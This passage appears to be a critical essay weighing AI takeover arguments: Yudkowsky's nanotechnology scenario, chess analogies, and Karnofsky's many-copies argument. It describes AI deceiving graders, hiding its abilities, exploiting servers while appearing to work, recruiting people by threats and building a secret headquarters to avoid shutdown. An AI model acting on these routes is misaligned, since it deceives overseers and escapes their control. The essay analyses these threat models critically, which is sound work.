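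Smalley did not show that mechanosynthesis is impossible. He ended by taking Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that none exists, which doesn't follow. Drexler, asked for specific chemistry, answered mostly with general principles. The New Atlantis (2004) said nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, while Open Philanthropy found "little consensus" on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible.

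The letters show that Drexler's proposal differs from Yudkowsky's scenario. Drexler told Smalley that he meant desktop-sized factories, with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop his idea, explains in *What is a Nanofactory?* that the machine would need electrical power, cooling, and a supply of simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas. Yudkowsky's machines would have to work outdoors and find their own energy and materials. MIRI believes that machines of Drexler's kind could do this, much as trees build wood largely from air. *grey goo is unlikely* gives reasons to doubt it. For example, a microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, and one that contains a rare material will struggle to find more of it, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

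### What happened when people tried

titotal looked into what became of the Nanofactory Collaboration. It started in the early 2000s, with Freitas and Merkle as its chief members, and planned to assemble things from diamondoid. To most chemists the word means a family of small, very stable cages of carbon and hydrogen. Supporters of Drexler's program use it more loosely for almost any strong, stiff material at that scale. The group hoped to have large-scale assembly of molecular structures working by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

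One of its papers simulates a single step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair attaches easily, but the tool can tear it off again when pulling away, because that takes less energy than leaving it there. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper found that germanium worked reliably, which titotal considered unlikely. The simulated tools also tended to fuse when two of them touched.

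The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got far enough to test any of this. Moriarty told titotal that ten months of work on diamond produced only a few blurry images of its surface. On silicon, his team could restore a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to carry the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and bring it back. They gave up on diamond and moved to silicon, where they operated a tiny mechanical switch. As of 2023, Moriarty said, nobody had used this kind of microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. titotal guessed that it was at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if it was possible at all.

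This is decent evidence that the technology is very hard for people, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, since the project was small and underfunded and nearly all its members were theorists. It also concerns a superintelligence only indirectly, as a commenter complained. titotal explicitly set aside an intelligence explosion for most of the analysis.

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins rather than microscope probes. Cells use proteins to make hard materials such as bone and wood, and MIRI's supplement suggests that proteins could also build the first tools for handling atoms. Drexler had proposed something similar. This approach avoids the need for a microscope, but the chemical problems remain. titotal asks how a machine made of protein would stop two tools from sticking together, and doubts that a wobbly biological arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled one.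 The scenario also depends on a sequence of steps from the first proteins to the diamond-like machines, which nobody has described.

### What AlphaFold settled

Yudkowsky writes in the list that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without planet-sized computers. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds of them, which folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the sequence by simulating the physics takes an enormous amount of computing. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is a neural network that learned from known structures instead of simulating the folding, and for many proteins its predictions come close to the accuracy of experiments. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for having assumed for more than a decade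 that a superintelligence could predict protein structures, since a program nowhere near superintelligence then did it. He is also right that a problem that looks hopeless by brute force can still have a shortcut.

But AlphaFold learned its shortcut from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent about half a century working out. No such collection exists for diamond-like machines, because nobody has made any. Predicting the shape of a given protein is also only part of what the scenario requires. The AI has to find a sequence that will do a particular job, and then get many different proteins to assemble themselves into a working factory, neither of which AlphaFold 2 does.

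By 2025 researchers could use AI to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and laboratory tests often confirmed that some of the designs worked. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported the first complete AI-designed genomes that worked in the laboratory. The genomes were for a virus that infects only bacteria and has about 5,400 letters of DNA. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Many people would have found this surprising in 2022. But the researchers started from a virus that biologists have studied for decades, and they had to make the designs to find out which ones worked. Designing a factory that builds things unlike anything in nature is a much larger step.

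### Thought against experiment

The disagreement over nanotechnology is largely about how much an AI could work out by thinking. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement, MIRI admits that experiments would slow an AI down and illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours on horseback and one in the shop. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast shortens the trip to 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast overall, because the hour in the shop is unchanged.

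The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project would take people 20 years, 18 spent thinking and two spent waiting for results. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about 16 hours, but the project would still take two years.

MIRI replies that the two years would shrink as well. A good enough reasoner will notice that old data already contain the answer to some questions. It can replace one slow, reliable test with many fast, unreliable ones, or combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards. It can design faster equipment. Sometimes it can skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. MIRI cites Einstein's general relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data during the eclipse of 1919. Careful thinkers didn't need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit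 that Newton's did not. MIRI's other main example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years. Researchers finished it two years early, and mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods.

These examples support MIRI's case less than they appear to. Einstein was looking for a short set of equations about gravity, and astronomers had already collected the observations he needed. Someone building a new kind of machine needs thousands of specific facts about how its materials behave, and perhaps no one has recorded them. Moriarty's trouble with the microscope tip was of this kind, and the theoretical papers on tool design contained no hint of it. Finishing the genome project in thirteen years instead of fifteen was far from explosive progress, though the final rush does show that better tools can speed up work a great deal.

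Simulation can replace only some of the missing experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics can be solved exactly only for very small systems, so chemists use approximations, and titotal notes that a good calculation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One commenter reasonably replied that a patient AI could easily wait weeks or months if nobody was watching it.

The number of experiments that must be done in sequence may matter most. An AI could run a thousand experiments in parallel without losing much time. But if each experiment depends on the last and takes a week, fifty would take almost a year, while five would take little more than a month. Nobody knows how many nanotechnology would require. MIRI guesses that the testing phase would be short. Most people who have worked in a laboratory would guess a long one, though their experience is of human scientists.

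### Making it without anyone noticing

The scenario cleverly avoids factories. A hacker alone could not switch an existing factory to making nanomachines. People would have to redesign the production line, order parts months in advance and find out why the first batch didn't work, and by then many of them would know that something odd was going on. Yudkowsky's AI needs only one helper and a few orders from companies that already fill such orders for anyone.

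The plan can stay secret only if the proteins can build the next stage by themselves. If the first factory needs special equipment, or a steady supply of power and purified chemicals, the AI would have to hire contractors again. So the plan's secrecy and its physical possibility both depend on the same missing sequence of steps. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build Drexler's machines if they looked for one.

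The helper has to do some laboratory work, so it matters how well AI can guide a person through it. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so one more success in the AI group would have almost closed the gap. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

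The trial is weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's argument. The models were far from superintelligent, and better ones have come out since. The researchers also tested whether a chatbot could help beginners do work that experts already know how to do. The difficult part of Yudkowsky's scenario is the design, which the AI does itself, and an AI with money could hire a professional rather than a beginner. The result does fit Moriarty's experience that plenty of good information does not guarantee success in the lab.

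MIRI says that machines of Drexler's kind could double in number every hour, so one machine would become about 17 million after a day and 280 trillion after two. Freitas calculated that such machines could consume all life on Earth in under three days. MIRI concedes that he mixed cautious and generous assumptions and that the true figure might be thirty days, but either would be fast enough. Nearly all the time goes into inventing and building the first machine, and the AI has to stay ahead of its competitors during that period.

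### What other AIs would be doing by then

Christiano's objection about this period is that other AIs would already have transformed research or killed people in less exotic ways. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that the scenario would happen if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. But he doesn't think anybody will be in that position, because he expects slightly weaker AIs to come first.

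Yudkowsky could answer that the weaker AIs might hide their abilities until one of them is ready, but Christiano thinks that training makes this unlikely. Developers constantly reward AIs for impressive results, so training selects against an AI that holds back. He therefore expects people to have seen something only slightly less impressive before any AI can develop nanotechnology. He also expects the first big AI-driven projects to be large collaborations rather than the work of a single AI that privately invents a whole new industry. In these collaborations, AIs trained on many small tasks would combine their skills, at first with many people involved.

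This seems to me the most damaging objection to the scenario as a forecast, because it holds even if nanotechnology is feasible. It is weaker if the leading AI improves very quickly, since a lead of a few months might then be enough. The objection is also less reassuring than one might expect, because better science would spread dangerous tools as well as improve people's defenses, and being killed by more ordinary means would be just as bad. Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. He and Yudkowsky disagree much more about how the world would get to that point than about what would happen afterwards.

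### The route in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares left this scenario out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they wrote for a general audience. The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI developed by a fictional company called Galvanic. MIRI's supplement explains that they deliberately gave Sable no general ability to build things atom by atom. It adds that its guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument.

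Sable uses biology instead. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes that the group AI in Context made when it retold the story in a video. In the book, Sable runs on 200,000 chips at once and in sixteen hours does about as much thinking as a person could in 14,000 years, if each of its steps is worth one English word. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but doesn't, to avoid attracting attention. Later it builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine, and a pandemic spreads around the world in several waves. *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, describes the weapon as a laboratory-engineered cancer.

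AI in Context dropped several of Sable's special abilities, such as thinking as one mind across all its chips, and had it run as many separate copies, as current language models do. The group thought more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to cause a similar disaster.

Engineered disease is an easier assumption to defend than nanotechnology, because diseases already exist and nobody has to invent a new branch of chemistry first. MIRI still thinks the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence finds something at least as powerful as nanotechnology and humanity "just loses". However, a disease would achieve only half of what point 2 describes. It can kill people, but it can't run a power station or make computer chips, so an AI that takes this route must keep enough of the economy going until it can manage without humans. That takes longer than killing everyone at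 once, and the people still alive in the meantime may notice what is happening.

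## Chess engines and strategies that humans cannot foresee

If an engineered disease would leave too many survivors, or nanotechnology didn't work, a superintelligence could look for another plan. Yudkowsky doesn't think people can list its alternatives, but he still thinks he can predict that it would win, and for many years he has used chess to explain why.

### Predicting the result without the moves

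In an October 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky was not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's move in a given position, he could only name the best move he could find himself, which would be the same for both. But he still expected Kasparov to win, so his belief that Kasparov was better had to be a belief about how the game would end.

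He later called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected Vinge's story about a superhumanly intelligent person because he thought nobody could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. They did know that it would try to win, and the better it became, the more confident they could be that it would win.

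Arbital separates the two kinds of prediction with a thought experiment. A spectator writes down, on each turn, how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She has the same expectations about both players' next moves, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move also means opposite things. If Deep Blue makes it, she has probably missed something good, but if RandomBlue makes it, it is probably a blunder. (Her two sets of beliefs can differ in this way only because she can't calculate where all the possible moves lead.)

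The reasoning is sound, but it predicts a win only when the stronger player's position makes one possible. Deep Blue would lose if it started with only its king. We can expect a very strong player to do about as well as its position allows, and in ordinary chess both sides start with the same pieces. Nothing guarantees that humanity and a superintelligence would start in equal positions, so MIRI needs a separate argument about how good the AI's starting position would be.

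### The air conditioner

In point 28 of the list, Yudkowsky says that people cannot mentally check all the possibilities an AI examines in a field where it is smarter than they are. In the next two points, he argues that inspecting the AI's plans wouldn't make people safe either, because a plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. He adds that if they could work out all of a plan's effects, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field.

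Chess illustrates only part of this. A chess player knows every rule but loses because she can't follow the consequences far enough. In point 36, Yudkowsky describes a worse situation, in which a thirteenth-century reader is shown the correct design for an air conditioner and still can't see why the air comes out cold. The machine works because a fluid heats up when a pump compresses it and cools when it expands. She has never heard of this, and could study the design for years without learning it.

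Yudkowsky thinks people are in much the same position with their own brains. He mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, and afterimages from bright light. He concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has learned the right replies can always draw. But human minds are complicated and poorly understood, so he expects an AI to find ways of influencing its operators that they would not understand even if they saw the plan. He therefore thinks that locking an AI in a computer and letting it do nothing but talk to people will work only for fairly weak systems.

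Many researchers who reject other parts of the list accept this much. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the views of eight team members on each point, and points 28 and 36 were among those with the most agreement. The members were more divided on whether people could check a plan powerful enough to save the world. One member objected that verifying an answer is easier than producing it. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the same point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, using the example of quantum mechanics, which took physicists a very long time to discover but can be learned by undergraduates.

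This helps when the AI is honest and its answer has a short explanation. An honest designer could teach the thirteenth-century reader enough physics to understand the air conditioner, but a deceptive one would leave out the important part. She could refuse to build anything she didn't understand, but then she would have no air conditioner. Some good answers also have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman's own example is a chess program that gives up its queen because it has a reply to every possible response, and to every response after that.

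The air conditioner example also leaves out how the designer learned the physics. People learned it through many experiments, just as they discovered afterimages by looking at bright things. An AI would likewise have to discover an unknown fact about human brains before exploiting it. It would have a lot of evidence, since people have written so much about themselves and will talk to it all day. There is no comparable record for nanotechnology, so the example fits persuasion better than nanotechnology.

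### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into a prediction:

expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 percent. With a rating gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9 percent, and with a gap of 800 it is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Each further 400 points divides the weaker player's odds by ten.

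Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are rated above 3600. The Elo formula then gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.6 percent, or three draws in a hundred games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps tune chess programs, expects people to do much worse. He writes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that one of these programs would win every ordinary game against any human, except perhaps for a single draw in many thousands. One draw in 5,000 games would be a score of 0.01 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of 1,600 points instead of about 700.

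The formula explains only part of this discrepancy. A rating summarizes results against a particular group of opponents, and only differences within that group are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and people by playing other people, so few games connect the two scales. Even the scales used for humans differ a lot. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives one program's performance in a single set of games as 2582 on the international chess federation's blitz scale and 3036 on the website Chess.com's. If two players on the same scale had those ratings, the weaker would be expected to score only about 7 percent of the points against the stronger.

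The formula is also crude at the extremes. It gives a casual player rated 1100 a one in 1.3 million chance against the engine Stockfish 14. The physicist titotal, who was calculating his own odds, thought his real chance was about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. The numbers show how quickly a skill gap makes results one-sided, but they can't be used to estimate how far above humanity a superintelligence would be, because there are no ratings for skill at taking over the world.

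### Starting without a queen

Chess does offer a way to test skill against resources. A stronger player can give odds, which means starting without some of her pieces.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this with Stockfish. When the program started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, it scored about even. When it was missing only a rook, he lost about 20 games before his first draw and needed about 30 more for his first win. His method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count a queen is worth nine points, so he began with 39 points against 30, or 30 percent more. If both sides lost their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, or 50 percent more.

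titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought discussing the details was pointless because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, and that people who discovered a hostile AI early might have a much larger advantage.

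The general point is right, because a large enough deficit will defeat any amount of skill. But Stockfish was a poor test of how large the deficit has to be. It looks for moves that hold up against the best replies, and when it is a queen down, every move loses to the best replies. It doesn't look for the moves that a particular kind of opponent will find hardest to answer.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, now has versions made to play without some of their pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of people's games against one of these versions, says that it works by exploiting weaknesses in human play. A commenter there adds that Leela trains against neural networks that imitate people. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, from late 2024, rated the version without a queen at 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time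 the human had. titotal's rating for medium-length games on the same website was 1600. Even against an opponent at the bottom of that range, the rating formula would give him an expected score of about 9 percent, compared with the 90 percent he scored against Stockfish.

The best human players have also had trouble. According to Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024), the Czech grandmaster David Navara started with an extra knight in March 2024 and beat Leela 7–3 through careful preparation and simple play. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a newer version then gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman the same handicap and won 14 of 18 games, with two draws. At the same time limit, the earlier engine Komodo Dragon had won only three of 21 such games against grandmasters and lost ten. If the grandmasters were about equally strong, the newer Leela was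 roughly 400 Elo points stronger than Komodo Dragon at these odds, though 39 games are too few for a precise estimate.

*Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela in May 2025 despite starting with an extra knight. He later played with an extra rook and lost 9.5–4.5. Kaufman says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that this result surprised Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Nakamura had drawn a match of very fast games in which Leela played without a queen.

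These were fast games, however. Nakamura had three minutes per game with the extra knight, plus two seconds a move, and Kaufman thought that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would have made the match about even. A better test took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which strong club players and a few masters had 90 minutes each and started a rook ahead. Leela played quickly, with up to a dozen games running at once on a home computer, and won 18, drew eight and lost five. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent. The Leela team member who ran the program estimates that, at this speed, an international master with an extra rook or a strong grandmaster with an extra knight would be an even match for it.

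He estimates that human players gain about 600 points from having 90 minutes instead of three. Time to think is therefore a large resource too. People would have far more chances to use their other resources against a plan that takes a year than against an attack that is over within hours.

An advantage in material is also worth more to people who know how to use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake. Similarly, governments own nearly all the world's weapons and power stations, but how much this helps them against an AI depends on whether they can agree that it is attacking them and on what they do next.

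Even Leela, starting without its bishops and knights, lost to a commenter on the data who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life. He won on about his tenth try. The published results may also overstate Leela's strength, since people who begin to win tend to stop or choose a harder setting. But anybody who had judged from Stockfish that a queen was a big enough advantage would have badly underestimated a better-adapted opponent. People trying to guess a safe margin against a superintelligence have much less evidence to go on.

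### Where the world is unlike a chessboard

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Both chess players can always see all the pieces. An AI planning a takeover couldn't see inside every government office, though people couldn't see all of its plans either. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against each other all favor the more intelligent side. Hidden information didn't stop a program called Libratus from beating four professional poker players in 2017.

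A more serious difference is that chess programs can practice the whole game. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero could try a move, see what happened, and go back to the same position, and that it had relatively few legal moves to choose from. The Leela odds programs had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and could start again after a loss. An AI trying to take over the world could rehearse parts of its plan in simulation, but it would be carrying out the whole plan for the first time, and people might switch it off if they caught it.

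Barak and Edelman mainly argue that being smarter helps less with long-term strategy than with engineering, because the distant future is hard to forecast. Sophisticated models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends, until no model beats the seasonal average. They think the same holds for forecasts about companies and countries. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, where heads of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, firms would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent. They also expect that people facing a superintelligence would have AI tools of their own, which would make them much stronger opponents than unaided humans.

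The Swedish figures cover only the human range, and leaders need other talents that an AI might also have. The argument about forecasting counts against very elaborate schemes, especially ones that depend on guessing how thousands of people will react. But a planner doesn't have to foresee everything, because it can watch what happens and adjust. A takeover doesn't have to depend mainly on long-term strategy either. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at hacking and much of scientific discovery, and the plan in which an AI orders proteins by email consists mostly of science. One of their readers objected that they would have to show that every strategy fails, because an AI needs only one that works. That demands too much of them, since they claim only that an overwhelming advantage is unlikely, but the general tendency they describe does leave room for exceptions.

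MIRI argues that most of the differences between chess and the real world make things worse for people. Nobody can invent a new chess piece halfway through a game, but a superintelligence could use the many regularities in the world that nobody has discovered yet. This is a good reason to expect surprises. But the AI wouldn't know these regularities at the start either, so this part of MIRI's argument depends on how quickly and secretly the AI could do research, as well as on how clever it is.

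Hacking is probably the real contest most like chess. An attacker can often install the target's software on its own machine, attack it as many times as it likes, and see at once whether the attack has worked. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools will write much more software that they can prove secure, which would bring computer security closer to tic-tac-toe. But a proof covers only what people thought to describe. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighboring cells. A proof about the software alone would not have revealed this, so attacks on computers can also use physical effects that defenders do not foresee.

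It is harder to say how much superior intelligence helps with persuasion. Barak and Edelman doubt that it helps much, and mention how difficult it is to talk a dog out of a bone. People do get bones away from dogs, but usually by means other than argument. An AI couldn't restart a conversation with someone who had become suspicious, but it could choose among millions of other people and would need to persuade only a few of them.

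An open war would most resemble an odds game in which the AI starts with far fewer pieces. titotal observes that it is hard to outthink a missile flying at a server farm at 800 kilometers an hour. One of his readers replied that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. In that case, it would have to gather resources in secret or get them openly from people who thought it was on their side.

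## The rival argument from numbers, and why MIRI did not rely on it

An AI could openly gain a great many resources if it were so useful that people kept making more copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, built an argument on this possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published in the same month as Yudkowsky's list. He calls the route through superintelligence the "standard" argument and summarizes Bostrom's version, in which a superintelligence could hack software around the world, manipulate people, and design weapons that are cheap and quick to build. He expects this to convince many readers, but he doesn't think the danger depends on it. He argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

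He leaves aside why AIs would attack anyone. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the AIs would succeed. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. People would be right to worry about those humans, he says, even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

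### Counting the copies

Karnofsky takes his numbers from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. A developer needs a vast amount of computing power for training, and still has access to it when training ends. If the developer then uses the same amount to run the finished AI, the number of copies that can work for a year is

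copies = operations used in training / (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, so the developer could run about 317 million copies for a year. He rounds this to 300 million in the footnote and writes "several hundred million" in the main text, which is slightly generous. He puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6 percent of it, near the bottom of his range of 5 to 10 percent. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one.

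Counting each copy as one worker understates the copies' labor, because copies don't sleep. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. If each copy thinks at human speed, 317 million of them would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time employees.

Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. The AI takes a tenth as much computing power to run as she estimated, and its training takes ten times as much as she expected to be available in 2036, the year in which Karnofsky sets his example. He chose the numbers to describe an AI that arrives fairly early, and says her central assumptions would give even more copies, because the AI would then need more training and arrive later. But if the AI arrives early and takes more computing power to run, or less to train, the number of copies falls quickly.

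| Operations for training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

Even 3.2 million copies would outnumber the American armed forces, though they would be a tiny fraction of humanity. Karnofsky treats his own figure as a starting point. The copies could earn money to buy more computers, and they could research ways to run more copies on each computer. He thinks their population could soon reach billions.

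### A headquarters safe from shutdown

Karnofsky admits that people could still switch off the computers, which would be an obstacle for the AIs, especially if most of them ran in a few large data centers that an army could attack. The AIs would therefore behave well as long as people were putting them to work in companies, robots and weapons. Meanwhile, they would look for what he calls an AI headquarters, a place where they could run servers and factories without interference.

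AIs might recruit people to rent property for a headquarters by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover. The headquarters would be in human names, so the authorities would have trouble recognizing it. AIs might also exploit security flaws in a company's servers to work on their own projects while appearing to work on the company's. If they already operated enough military drones, they could defend some territory openly or make a deal with a government.

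The headquarters would then grow by earning money and buying more computers. Karnofsky thinks people might hesitate to attack it even after noticing it, as they do with many small countries that could do a lot of damage in return. Meanwhile, its AIs could develop weapons or sell robots with hidden back doors, until they were strong enough to ask for help from the AIs that people were still using.

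He spells this out in an appendix and calls it speculative. Any of these steps could fail, but the AIs could try several at once. His scenario also requires much less new science than Yudkowsky's nanotechnology, since criminals and spies already rent servers under false names.

Karnofsky doesn't explain why the AIs would turn on people, but Cotra proposed an explanation in July 2022. She imagined a company that trains one model on many kinds of tasks, rewards it based on human feedback, and takes only the obvious safety precautions that don't slow it down much. As the model gets better, it learns how its trainers think and how they grade it. Human graders make mistakes, so a model that always tries to get the highest grade will do better than one that is honest even when honesty lowers its grade. Cotra called this "playing the training game". The company would see good behavior throughout,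 and then deploy many copies to do research faster than people could follow. At that point the copies could do better by seizing control than by continuing to please their graders.

Cotra's argument fills a gap in Karnofsky's, because copies of one model would all have learned the same lesson. She presented it as what would probably happen if developers took no specific countermeasures. The argument depends on the model caring about something that a takeover would bring it, such as high grades in the future. Good performance in training doesn't prove that the model cares about any such thing.

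### How cheap the copies would be

Karnofsky's result depends on AIs needing far less computing to run than to train. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* checked this against language models, which learn from text divided into tokens (words or parts of words). Developers usually train a model on most of its text only once. Learning from a token and writing one take very roughly the same amount of computing, so a developer who uses as much computing to run the model as to train it gets about as much text from the model as it was trained on. The commenter thought the true amount might be ten times higher or lower.

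This gives a much smaller population. Suppose a model learns from 30 trillion tokens, and one AI worker processes ten tokens a second continuously. The worker will use about 315 million tokens in a year, so the computing that trained the model could support about 95,000 workers for a year. That would be an enormous research laboratory, but Karnofsky's figure is more than 3,000 times as large. His inputs imply that training takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, compared with 95,000 years in this example.

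The commenter expected developers to run short of new text and spend extra computing on larger models instead. Larger models take more computing to train and run, so the number of AI workers would level off while each one got better. But he thought the gap between the computing needed to train a model and to run it might keep growing if developers returned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

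They did return to it when discussing reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024. These models write out long stretches of working before they answer, so each job takes more computing. If a job that used to take 500 tokens now takes 50,000, the same computers can do only a hundredth as many jobs. The 95,000 workers become 950, and Karnofsky's 317 million copies become about 3 million. Two other factors raise the estimates. Developers train these models partly by having them attempt the same problems many times, which takes more computing, and a developer with more computing for training can also run more copies afterwards. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate the large one, so that each copy needs less computing.

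A developer can now choose, to some extent, between many quick AI workers and fewer that think for longer. Karnofsky noted a similar choice in a footnote, saying that a company might run fewer copies of a larger model and still get at least as much work done. So having fewer copies may not make AIs much weaker, if the computing used for each copy makes it more capable. This tradeoff also makes it harder to tell whether a group of AIs is winning by numbers or by ability.

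### What so many AIs would do

Hundreds of millions of new researchers would also need useful work. One reader who examined the 2036 scenario in detail asked how even a single firm would absorb a million new employees, since somebody would have to write their job descriptions and decide who reports to whom. The AIs could manage one another, but a new machine or medicine also needs prototypes, trials, permission from regulators, factories and customers. The same reader guessed that the first developer would have only six months to two years before rivals had similar AIs, which is not long for most of these steps. The AIs would probably concentrate on software and financial trading, which have fewer delays.

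At 2021 prices, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, the run would still cost between $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036. The reader concluded that governments would probably pay for such an AI and control it, with military uses in mind. They might build fortified sites with their own power supplies to protect it from foreign attack. A government worried about a rival country could thus give the AIs their headquarters without being deceived.

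The AIs would still need people to keep the power on. A commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argued that the AIs could not get rid of humanity until robots could run a basic economy, with drivers, miners and repair crews, and guessed that this would take at least many thousands of robots and perhaps a million. Someone replied that the AIs could use old chips and scrap metal for a long time, and that it would be fine if they took 30 years to start making chips again. That would reduce the number of robots needed, but the AIs would still need power every day.

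Karnofsky assumes that people will build most of these robots themselves because robots are profitable. Christiano expects that to happen quickly once AI does most research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he guesses that less than a year would separate a world in which AIs only do research and development from one in which they control armed robots everywhere. If so, the shortage of robots would protect people for a fairly short time, though still longer than in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI skips robots and goes straight to self-copying machines.

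### Whether the AIs would side with one another

Many people answer that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. Karnofsky finds this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI. But he says it fails if AIs have more in common with each other than with people and are willing to coordinate, because then only the total strength on each side matters. He says little about how they would coordinate, apart from a footnote suggesting they could open email accounts and write to each other.

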